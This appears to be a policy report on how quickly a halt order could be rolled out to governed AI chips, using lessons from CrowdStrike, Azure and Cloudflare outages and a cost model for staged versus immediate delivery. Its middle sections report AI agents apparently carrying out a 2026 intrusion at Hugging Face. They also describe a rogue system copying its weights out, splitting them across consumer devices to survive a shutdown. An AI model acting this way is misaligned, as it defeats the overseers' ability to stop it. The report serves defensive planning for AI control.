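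A guarantee processor could include a component that tests each new ruleset before the processor loads it, if its designers found room for one. This would catch a ruleset that crashed the processor, but not one that loaded correctly and set the FLOP limit too low. That error would show up only when permitted jobs began to stop.

Staging also offers no protection if people bypass it. On 9 October, less than three weeks before the larger outage, Azure Front Door's protection system blocked a different piece of bad data. Engineers doing a manual clean-up then bypassed the system, and the data reached production, mainly affecting Europe and Africa.

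### Where the days go

Most of the delay in a staged rollout is time deliberately allowed for faults to appear. A rollout with stages of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% has three observation periods, because nothing remains to hold back after the last stage. It takes three days if each period lasts 24 hours and half an hour if each lasts ten minutes. Delivery over a working connection adds little time compared with a day's wait.

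The cloud companies have made that choice very differently for different kinds of change.

| Change | Time to reach the whole service |
|---|---|
| Typical Amazon cloud service (2020) | Four or five business days |
| Google's cloud services | Typically one week |
| Azure Front Door: its own software | Two to three weeks |
| Azure Front Door: attack signatures and similar data | Over 12 hours of observation, for daily updates |
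| Azure Front Door: customers' settings, before October 2025 | 5 to 10 minutes |
| The same, December 2025 | About 45 minutes |
| The same, March 2026 | About 20 minutes |

Amazon's pipelines wait at least an hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later wave. For the five waves in Liguori's example, those minimums add up to about a day. The rest of the rollout time comes from further waits inside each wave, from the installation itself, and from hours when the pipeline may not start anything new. Amazon's teams avoid nights and weekends, and many avoid Fridays, because engineers take longer to respond then. Google Cloud lets a wave finish overnight but doesn't start another until business hours. An authority that followed these practices would take much longer to roll out a halt order signed on a Friday afternoon than one signed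 on a Monday.

Pausing a rollout can create its own risk, because many machines may update at once when it resumes. In a recent incident review in its *Azure status history*, Microsoft promises to make paused operating-system updates resume in stages "rather than resuming across large numbers of gateways at once". Governed chips that were switched off during a rollout could cause the same problem if they all fetched the update when they came back on.

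Azure Front Door is the clearest case of an operator slowing down after an outage. Its customers expect changes to their settings to take effect almost at once, and the industry norm was 5 to 10 minutes. After the outage on 29 October, Microsoft blocked all such changes for a week while it installed new safeguards. It then allowed them again, with more stages and longer waits, so each change took about 45 minutes. Once the Food Taster was running everywhere, Microsoft cut this to 20 minutes and planned to reach 15 by the end of April 2026, but it has not promised to return to 5. Microsoft's *Front Door FAQ* lists up to 20 minutes "for added safety", and *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, which covers its cloud in China, lists 15.

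Amazon has also found that better testing can replace some of the stages. S3 used to take six or seven steps to update the regions that come after its largest one. It now takes two steps, updating four regions first and then all the rest in parallel, but it still updates one data-centre zone at a time within each region. Amazon's engineers credit the tests that now run before release.

A halt order is probably best compared with the faster rows of the table. A few ten-minute stages would have a fair chance of catching a ruleset that immediately crashed chips or stopped permitted work, but they would miss faults that take a day to appear.

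Staging time also adds to the licence delay. Suppose the authority stages a new ruleset over three days, then requires it in every new licence. If licences last three days, an owner who refuses the update and renews just before the requirement starts can keep the old rules for six days from the start of the rollout. Ten-minute licences would shorten that to three days and ten minutes, nearly all of it due to the rollout. The authority could overlap the two waits by making every licence it signs during the rollout expire when the last stage begins. But if its servers failed around that time, every chip still waiting for the update would stop at once.

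### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure of an unstaged update came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike used staged rollout only for code. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how a new version of the Falcon program went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. A second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, held patterns for recognising new attacks, and CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code. To keep up with attackers, the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House Homeland Security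 Committee that they went "to all customers in one session" (*Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that Meyers also acknowledged they had not received the same quality checks as code.

The fault was five months old. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because all the test patterns accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. A stress test in March and the first four real updates that used the feature, in March and April, passed for the same reason.

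On 19 July one of two new patterns required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator approved it because the validator was also written for 21 inputs. The next time Windows reported any activity of this type, the program tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of its list. It had no check to prevent this, so it crashed. Because it ran inside the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

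The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Machines that connected later were safe, but those that already had the file had stored it on disk. Because the Falcon driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same, many of these machines crashed on every restart before they could download the correction. Aspire's *CrowdStrike BSOD Workground Guide* (2024) told technicians to start such machines in Windows' Safe Mode and repair them by hand, which might also require the disk's encryption key. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

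Staging would almost certainly have limited the damage. The fault hit essentially every Windows machine with a recent version of Falcon, and it appeared as soon as a common event occurred. With p close to 1, a handful of canaries and an observation period of minutes would have been enough to catch it. The health check would have had to count a silent machine as failed, because a crashed machine sends no error report.

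It is less clear that CrowdStrike could have observed each update for long. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because it is otherwise hard to tell which change caused a problem. At 10 to 12 updates a day, each canary would have to finish in a little over two hours.

CrowdStrike fixed the bug by correcting the number of inputs and adding the missing check. It also began testing every new pattern inside the program that would read it. The company now tests new patterns on its own systems first, according to *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec global outage*, from Rep. Morgan Luttrell's office. It then releases them to a canary group and to successively wider "rings" of customers, waiting after each step and reversing the release if problems appear. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that customers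 can choose to receive new patterns early or later.

A halt order for governed chips would closely resemble the CrowdStrike update. It would be a small piece of data, written in a hurry, for firmware that had already passed a careful rollout, and it might be the first to use some part of that firmware. Designers would be tempted to exempt rulesets from staging because they are "only" data, which is the distinction CrowdStrike made. Amazon and Google put configuration changes through the same stages as code. A guarantee processor that crashed on a bad ruleset would presumably leave its AI chip blocked, since a design that let the chip run whenever the processor crashed would be easy to abuse. The processor therefore needs some minimal part that can still accept a signed correction when everything else on it has failed.

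### Owners bound first and owners bound last

CrowdStrike can let customers choose when they receive an update because they all want the protection, but the owner of a governed chip may not want the new rule at all. If owners could choose, those the rule restricts would ask to receive it last. The volunteers for the canary group would mostly be owners the rule doesn't affect, and their chips are the least likely to reveal its faults.

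The authority has to assign the stages, and until the last one, the order binds some chip owners and not others. If each stage multiplies the number of chips covered by ten, 90% of chips still run under the old rules when the last observation period ends. An Amazon customer who gets a new feature on Thursday instead of Monday loses little, but a state that stops a military AI project on Monday loses three days of work while its rival carries on until Thursday.

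*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of a version of this problem in a scheme where states are merely expected to install updates and chips cannot undo them. Some states could then quietly delay until their rivals had updated, leaving them "the only ones with the ability to break the new rules". The paper's remedy is to give every ruleset an expiry date, which limits how long a state can stall, but a three-month lifetime would still allow a long head start. A staged rollout deliberately creates a shorter gap of the same kind, and whoever sets the order of the stages chooses who benefits.

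The authority could bind the same share of every state's chips at each stage, first 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%, so that no state would gain much on the others. This would also make the canary group more representative. It works less well for states and companies with few chips, because the canaries have to be whole clusters, and a company with one cluster would have either all of its chips bound or none. The authority could draw lots to decide which of these states and companies go early, or rotate the early places from one update to the next.

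Another option is to install the new ruleset in stages but activate it everywhere at once. Until then, chips that already had it could record which jobs it would block without blocking them. Amazon's S3 team does something similar in what it calls shadow mode, where a new version processes copies of real requests and engineers compare its answers with the old version's. A trial like this would have exposed CrowdStrike's bug, because the crash came from evaluating the pattern, not from acting on it. It would also expose a limit set a thousand times too low.

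Shadow mode doesn't test the blocking itself, so the first test comes when every chip starts blocking at once. It also gives advance notice, because FlexHEG's firmware is meant to be open to inspection. Owners in the first stage could presumably read the new rule and warn everyone else days before it took effect. That is harmless and probably welcome for an ordinary treaty change, but a company targeted by a halt could use those days to finish its training run.

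## How long a halt can wait and when speed is worth the risk

Three days of staging would ruin the response to some emergencies and make almost no difference to others. Whether speed is worth the risk depends on how much harm could happen in those three days and how likely a rushed order is to go wrong.

### Deadlines from minutes to months

The shortest deadlines come from theft. Suppose intruders have reached a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the intruders can send out 10 gigabits a second, copying them takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A rollout with just three ten-minute observation periods would finish after the copying did, even if someone noticed the theft as it began.

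A halt order may be the wrong tool here, because weights usually sit on storage servers as well as on AI chips, and blocking the chips may not interrupt the copying. A slower outgoing connection would help more, since the same theft takes 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. The order could still be useful afterwards, by keeping the stolen model from running on governed chips. To do that, it would have to take effect before the thieves find enough chips, which could take them hours or weeks.

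Large training runs leave far more time. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs. The run takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, so a two-day delay in stopping it allows less than 2% of the run's total computing. But in those two days the cluster would perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than the EU AI Act's threshold for a whole training run.

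The delay matters most near the end of a training run. If the authority learns of the run at a random moment, there is a 2.6% chance that the run will finish during a three-day rollout. With a million chips, the same run takes less than 12 days, and the chance rises to 26%. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so a company that has to stop at 97% keeps a model nearly as good as the finished one. The halt has to take effect before the model becomes dangerous, which may happen well before the run ends and which nobody may be able to predict.

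Detecting that a state has broken a treaty will probably take much longer than delivering a halt order. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, published an example treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used.

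For treaty breaches, most of the time that could be saved is in detection. Suppose inspectors visit each site every 90 days. A breach that begins at a random time runs for 45 days on average before the next visit, even if inspectors catch every breach. Rolling out the halt order over three days adds about 7% to that, and the states may spend longer than three days arguing about what the inspectors found. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes that states commit to developing and testing infrastructure to "swiftly detect and halt" dangerous AI development.

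The exception is a breach that a rival state has discovered itself and is threatening to end by force. The deadline then depends on how long the rival is willing to wait, and a visible halt within hours could be very valuable even if the training run had months to go.

### A model outside its operator's control

The deadline for a halt is hardest to set when an AI system is acting outside its operator's control, because it depends on how far the system has spread. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), all of MIRI, discuss this case in an appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They describe the paper's ideas as "relatively nascent" and a starting point for later work.

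The responders first have to find out which hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. If it is running only in data centres, turning it off is fairly simple. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, cyber weapons, and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area.

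A halt order for governed chips cannot stop copies running on other machines, so it has to arrive before the system copies itself to them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the period before that happens the "self-exfiltration window". During this window, the system is already capable and independent, but it still relies on computers and networks that responders can identify and has not yet set up a distributed presence.

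The theft calculation gives a rough idea of how short the window could be. A system with 2 terabytes of weights and a 10-gigabit connection could send out a full copy of itself in 27 minutes. The copy wouldn't have to run straight away. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and reassembles itself once the authorities relax their measures. The system would survive the halt, although it would run slowly.

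Some of the measures in MIRI's appendix would allow more time for a halt instead of speeding it up. Strong identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms would make it harder for a rogue system to acquire machines and money. Barnett and colleagues also propose fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to keep a failure caused by AI from cascading. These would limit the damage even if the halt came late.

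The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how quickly a real incident can unfold. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's investigation found that the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. CTech reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf also gave 11 to 13 July as the dates of the intrusion itself. The agents carried out about 17,600 automated actions in those two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which works out to nearly 300 an hour.

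Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to check its own systems. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

A halt order issued on 20 July would have been a week late whether it took ten minutes or three days to deliver. Delivery time would have mattered if the warning had come earlier. Axios reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which means by about 10 July. An order issued then could have been staged over half an hour and still arrived in time, but with three days of staging it would have reached the last chips at about the time the intrusion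 ended.

The speed of a rollout therefore matters only if someone is watching closely enough to give an early warning. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in April and June 2025, in which participants had to respond to a time-sensitive loss of control at a leading AI lab. Monitoring and response turned out to lag well behind what current models could do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that the industry has no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without them, responders could spend the warning time deciding whether they had an emergency.

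### Weighing the delay against a fault

The choice between staging an order and sending it to every chip at once depends on five quantities:

- r, the expected harm from each hour of delay
- T, the number of hours that staging takes
- p, the chance that the order contains a fault that would hit the whole fleet
- C, the cost of such a fault if it reaches every chip
- s, the share of the fleet that the fault reaches before staging catches it

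If the authority sends the order everywhere at once, the expected cost of a fault is pC. If it stages the order, it accepts rT of extra harm from the delay, but a fault now costs only sC, so the total is rT + psC. Sending the order at once is better when

rT > p(1 − s)C.

With p = 5%, C = $2 billion, s = 1% and T = 72 hours, the right-hand side is $99 million. Dividing by 72 hours gives a threshold of about $1.4 million an hour. If waiting does more harm than that, the authority should skip the stages. All these figures are illustrative. For a fleet of a million chips, a C of $2 billion is $2,000 a chip. If an hour of a chip's work is worth $10 to the people who rely on it, $2,000 is the loss from an outage of a little over eight days, slightly less than CrowdStrike's customers needed to get nearly all their machines back.

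The rule counts the full 72 hours as delay from staging because the chips that the order is meant to stop will probably be in the last stage. If the stages reach 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then all of the fleet, a day apart, the average wait per chip is 69 hours.

The table changes one figure at a time. The last column shows the cheaper choice and its expected cost if waiting does $2 million of harm an hour.

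| Change to the example | Skip the stages if waiting costs more than | Cheaper choice at $2 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 million an hour | Send at once, $100 million |
| Staging takes 30 minutes | $198 million an hour | Stage, $2 million |
| p is 1% | $275,000 an hour | Send at once, $20 million |
| p is 20% | $5.5 million an hour | Stage, $148 million |
| C is $20 billion | $14 million an hour | Stage, $154 million |
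| C is $20 million | $14,000 an hour | Send at once, $1 million |
| s is 10% | $1.25 million an hour | Send at once, $100 million |

An authority can improve its position in three ways. It can shorten the stages, which lowers T and leaves so little to gain from skipping them that it would rarely want to. It can also limit the order to 1% of the fleet, which lowers C to $20 million, or test the order in advance, which lowers p. Either of these reduces the expected cost of acting quickly. The size of the early stages matters much less, since raising s from 1% to 10% moves the threshold by less than a tenth.

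The $2 million figure for 30-minute staging is too low because it assumes that half an hour catches as many faults as three days. If staging catches only a share q of faults, the test becomes rT > pq(1 − s)C. If half an hour catches 60% of faults, the expected cost rises to about $42 million, because the other 40% still reach every chip. That is still less than half the cost of sending the order at once.

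Some harm comes all at once rather than building up by the hour. A theft or a training run may do almost no harm until it is complete and then cause a large loss, H. In these cases, H multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls within the staging time replaces rT. That chance was 2.6% in the 116-day training run, so H would have to exceed $3.8 billion to justify skipping the stages. If the authority is certain to miss the deadline by staging and certain to meet it by skipping the stages, H only has to exceed $99 million.

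H and r include only the harm that a faster order would prevent. If a theft will finish before even an immediate order can arrive, rushing the order does not reduce the harm and still risks an outage.

### How often urgent fixes are wrong

Nobody has issued a halt order to governed chips, so the best available evidence for p is the record of ordinary software fixes. Engineers write these fixes, like halt orders, under pressure and in response to a problem that is already causing harm.

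Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, checked 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Three of the 19 revised patches turned out to be faulty again.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 study by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, found a similar rate in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. That is worrying for any rule that depends on many guarantee processors pooling their records. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote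 27% of the incorrect fixes. The author of an emergency rule may well be in the same position, because the people who understand the treaty probably didn't write the firmware.

These rates are too high to use directly for p because they mix two kinds of error. Some bad fixes leave part of the original problem in place, and others break something that used to work. An incomplete halt order counts as a missed halt, and only an order that stops permitted work can cause the outage that C measures.

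Roughly 7% of security fixes in open-source software are incomplete, and roughly 5% break something. Those estimates are extrapolated from 50 cases checked by hand, and they are probably low because they miss any later repair whose author didn't mention the earlier fix.

The 5% figure is the closest match to p, and the worked example uses it. It could be too high, because most software regressions affect only some users, whereas p is the chance of a fault that hits the whole fleet. It could also be too low, because it is a rate for fixes in general, and a rule that engineers write in three hours may do considerably worse. A range from 1% to 20% seems reasonable until somebody has run realistic drills.

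Newer studies explain why fixes are incomplete better than they measure how often this happens. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes. Some developers mistook a crash's symptoms for its cause, some overlooked similar modules with the same flaw, and some introduced a new logic error. The second mistake would be easy to make in a halt order. A rule might block large training runs that use one common way of dividing work among chips but allow runs that use another. A staged rollout would reveal the gap only if the authority included a test job of the second kind.

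A three-day rollout may miss many faults. In Beattie and colleagues' sample, the median time from a faulty patch's release to the first announcement of a problem was 17.5 days, and one took 500 days. If three days of staging caught only 40% of faults, the threshold in the worked example would fall from $1.4 million an hour to $550,000, because staging would provide less protection. A fault that wrongly blocks chips is much more conspicuous than most software bugs, so 40% is probably too pessimistic for halt orders. But the simple rule's assumption that staging catches every fault is still a mistake.

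### The timing of security patches

Beattie and colleagues collected their figures to work out when a system administrator should install a security patch, since installing it on the first day risks a faulty patch and waiting risks a break-in. Their model is the nearest formal precedent for deciding when to rush a halt.

It compares two expected costs at a time t after the patch comes out. Installing the patch costs the work of installing it, plus the cost of recovering from a bad patch multiplied by the chance that the patch is bad. Not installing it costs the recovery from a break-in multiplied by the chance of one. The chance that an apparently good patch is bad falls with time, as other users try it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for exploiting it. Beattie and colleagues advise patching at the earliest time when

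p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach,

where each e is an expense. The risk of a break-in varies so much from site to site that they could not estimate it in general. For administrators who can't estimate it either, they suggest patching at 10 or 30 days, the points at which the discovery of problems in their sample slowed noticeably.

The comparison with halts fails in two important ways. Administrators can wait because others go first, and Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. An authority that controls every chip has nobody to wait for and must choose who goes first. The model also assumes that one organisation bears the losses from both errors and delay. With a halt order, the chips' owners bear the losses from a faulty order, while delay may harm people in other countries who own no chips.

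Beattie and colleagues also deliberately leave out the option of switching off a vulnerable service. They think anyone who can manage without the service probably shouldn't be running it. A halt order makes that choice for someone else, who may not be able to manage without the service.

Beattie and colleagues also make a mathematical mistake when they say that the total risk is lowest where the two cost lines cross, which is not generally true. Suppose the expected cost of a fault is $100 million if the authority sends the order now, and halves with each day of testing. Suppose also that each day of waiting does $100 million of harm. The lines cross after about 15 hours, when the two costs add up to $128 million, but sending the order immediately would have cost $100 million. Because the harm from waiting starts at zero, following the crossing rule always means some delay, however urgent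 the case.

The better test is to compare the cost of the next period of waiting with the savings from it. This also lets the authority decide stage by stage. In the worked example, suppose the 5% chance of a fault is made up of 4 percentage points for faults that show within ten minutes, 0.8 for faults that take up to a day, and 0.2 for faults that appear later. Observing 0.1% of chips for ten minutes would then save about $80 million, which is worth the wait unless the harm exceeds $480 million an hour. Observing 1% of chips for a further day would save about $16 million, which is worth the wait only if the harm is below about $660,000 an hour. If the harm is between those two figures, the authority should wait ten minutes and then send the order to everyone.

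That wide range would probably cover many real emergencies, so the case for a very short first stage is much stronger than the case for a long rollout. This argument depends on most serious faults appearing quickly. CrowdStrike's fault did, but the Azure Front Door fault of October 2025 did not.

### Catastrophic risks and mistaken orders

The rule is easiest to apply to harms that people already know how to price, such as stolen trade secrets or damaged computers. But people often want a halt on AI chips because they fear something much worse, and opinions differ enormously on how likely that is.

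The loss from human extinction can be estimated using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of $10 million per life, which implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of dying. Applied to all 8.2 billion people, that makes extinction a loss of $82 quadrillion, before counting future generations.

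At that price, the threshold of $1.4 million an hour corresponds to a one-in-60-billion chance of extinction for each hour of delay. An official who put the chance at one in a million would set r at $82 billion an hour, about 60,000 times the threshold, while one who thought there was no danger would set it at zero. Officials would have no evidence during an emergency that could distinguish a risk of one in 60 billion from no risk, so the result of applying the rule would depend only on what each official already believed.

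Changing the price of a life makes little difference. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending, and suggests that each national government might act for its own citizens. If the US government counted only about 340 million Americans, the break-even chance would be one in 2.5 billion per hour, which is also impossible to measure.

A faulty halt order also has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. A worldwide halt might shut down AI systems that were defending power grids from attack, or a nuclear-armed state might take the sudden loss of its chips for the start of a war. If r includes every remote catastrophe that a delay might allow, C has to include every one that a faulty order might cause, and the result then depends on which ones the official happened to think of. In a later model of patch timing, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams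 treat secrecy and availability as separate goods that an organisation trades off. An authority would still have to decide how much of one it would give up for the other.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by severity rather than putting prices on them. The most drastic class, which includes shutting down power infrastructure, could affect billions of people and requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for this class because a false alarm would do so much harm, but also accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. These two positions are hard to reconcile in an actual emergency, because high confidence takes time and a system that is copying itself may leave only 27 minutes.

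The decision rule also doesn't help determine whether the order is right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alleged violation never happened, and that a mistaken halt of the whole fleet costs $2 billion. The expected cost of the mistake is $400 million, four times the expected cost of a fault in the worked example. Halting a canary group first would not reveal that the order was mistaken, so this cost is the same with or without stages and cancels out of the comparison.

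RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated meeting of senior US officials after a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found that correctly attributing the attack was key to shaping the international response. Attribution can take a long time, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

An authority with a little time should therefore usually check the evidence before using any of that time to stage the rollout. If one hour of checking cut the chance of a mistaken order from 20% to 10%, it would save $200 million, about twice what three days of staging saves in the example. The check would be worth making unless an hour's delay cost more than that. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for spotting a false alarm leaves time for a short check of this kind. The authority could also run the first ten-minute stage while investigators were still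 checking. If the evidence proved wrong, it would then have to withdraw the order from a thousand chips instead of a million.

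## Fast paths that skip or shorten the stages

A fast path delivers urgent changes by skipping or shortening the stages. Cloudflare has had one for years. The company carries web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites and filters out attacks, so it often has to update servers in hundreds of cities before attackers can exploit a new flaw. It publishes unusually frank reports when an update goes wrong.

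### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

In early December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a critical flaw in React, a popular open-source framework for building websites. Its firewall could examine only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, and engineers were raising the limit to one megabyte, the largest request that many React sites accept by default. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it released this change in stages.

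During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they switched it off. They did this through a global configuration system that has no stages and reaches every server within seconds.

The switch went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. Sites that relied on those servers and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules, which made up about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic, returned almost nothing but error pages. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic recovered at 09:12, 25 minutes after the problem began.

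The urgent change went through the stages, and the one that could have waited skipped them.

Cloudflare built this off-switch, which it calls a killswitch, to disable misbehaving rules quickly. Its engineers had used it several times before and followed a written procedure this time too, but nobody had applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, but later code failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist.

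A chip halt could easily fail in the same way. A guarantee processor might correctly block a training job, then crash while writing the job's usage report because the programmers assumed that every job produces one. Successful halts of other kinds of jobs would not reveal the bug.

### July 2019 and November 2025

Cloudflare's global outage of July 2019 also began with a change that wasn't urgent. According to *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), an engineer released a minor update to the rules that detect a common type of attack. A badly written search pattern in the update used up the processing capacity of every server handling web traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes, and traffic fell by as much as 80%.

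Cloudflare released ordinary software first to a site that only employees used, then to a few non-paying customers, then to three canary sites, over hours or days. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and they usually reached all of Cloudflare's machines worldwide within 2.29 seconds. The written procedure did not distinguish urgent rules from routine ones, and the team handled 476 rule changes in one 60-day period, about one every three hours.

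The faulty rule was running in a mode that recorded matches without blocking anything, but evaluating it still exhausted the processors. Shadow mode on governed chips would carry the same risk, because a ruleset that only records what it would block still runs on the guarantee processor. Shadow-mode trials should therefore go out in stages too.

Engineers ended the 2019 outage with a global off-switch. Traffic recovered within two minutes after they used it, but they needed five minutes to reach it. Their login system depended on the network that had failed, and they rarely used the bypass. Some of them had also lost their access because they hadn't logged in often enough.

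A file sent out automatically caused the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025. The file listed traits for recognising bots (Cloudflare, 2025). Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, the system regenerated the list from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. That day, a change to the database's permissions filled the list with duplicates. The servers normally received about 60 traits and had room for 200. When more than 200 arrived, the software crashed instead of keeping the previous list, and most traffic didn't flow normally again for three hours.

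Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, but the list it corrupted went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout made the fault harder to diagnose because good and bad lists alternated, depending on which part of the database produced them. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The repairs they planned afterwards included more global killswitches, but an existing one caused the December outage seventeen days later.

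Other companies have had similar failures. Datadog lost $5 million in 2023 after its machines all installed an operating-system update around the same time, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

### What Cloudflare changed and what it kept

After Cloudflare's 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming promised staged rollouts for firewall rules, with an exception for active attacks. After two outages in 2025, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) extended staged rollouts to every configuration change. It described near-instant deployment as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

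By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for any data file or control setting, including the kinds that failed in November and December. Servers that receive unreadable data now keep the old version. Cloudflare also built backup login routes for 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff.

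Cloudflare still has an emergency route. Snapstone's gradual rollouts apply "in most cases", and firewall rules have a published exception. According to the *WAF changelog overview*, a new rule normally spends a week recording matches before it blocks anything, but emergency releases fall outside this cycle. *WAF Release* (2026) lists 19 rule releases from 21 July to 14 October 2026 and labels five of them as emergencies. All eight new rules in those five releases started blocking immediately. The list doesn't show how quickly each rule was delivered, so these rules may still have reached the servers in short stages.

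### Installing the halting code in advance

In the noon example, engineers needed three hours to write the rule. An authority could instead write the halting code months earlier, send it through the normal stages and leave it inactive on every chip. The emergency message would then only have to activate the code and supply a few values, such as the FLOP limit. Cloudflare similarly ships some firewall rules disabled, which lets it test their performance in advance and lets customers activate them when needed.

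Installing the halt code early saves the time needed to write it. It should also lower p, the chance of a fault that hits the whole fleet, but only if the authority tests the code under the conditions in which it will run. Cloudflare's killswitch had been in place for a long time before it was first applied to an "execute" rule. Three types of halt, six chip models and four firmware versions would make 72 combinations, before counting the different jobs a chip might be running. An authority could test all 72 automatically with every firmware release, but it would have to keep doing so through years without an emergency.

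Early installation also gives owners time to study the halting code. If the firmware is open, a company could read exactly what triggers a halt and design its training run to avoid it. Owners would not have had time to study a rule written during the emergency. A saboteur who can forge an order could also use the inactive code to stop every chip.

### Few message types, strict values

If the code is already on the chip, the emergency message can be a short form. The form below has five fields, and the guarantee processor rejects any order with a value outside the permitted range.

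| Field | Permitted values | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop jobs above a FLOP limit, or stop all jobs | Untested behaviour |
| FLOP limit | 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ | Entering 10²³ instead of 10²⁶ |
| Chips covered | A list of chips, or the word ALL | Treating a blank as every chip |
| Duration | 15 minutes to 72 hours | A halt with no end |
| Order number | 1 to 1,000 higher than the last | Replaying an old order, or using up the numbers |

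The third row is based on a real mistake, described in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026). An automatic task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. When it queried a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, it left the value of the pending-deletion field empty. The database returned every block, and the task started deleting them all.

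The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Withdrawing them all at that rate would have taken a little over three hours, so working through the list gradually saved three-quarters of the blocks. The task was itself part of the safety programme that followed the 2025 outages, because it replaced a risky manual process.

The limit on how far order numbers can jump addresses a problem with version counters described in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers. An attacker who briefly controlled the system could issue the highest possible number, and devices that accept only rising numbers would then refuse everything that followed. Limiting each jump prevents this, and a chip that has missed a few hundred orders can still accept the next one.

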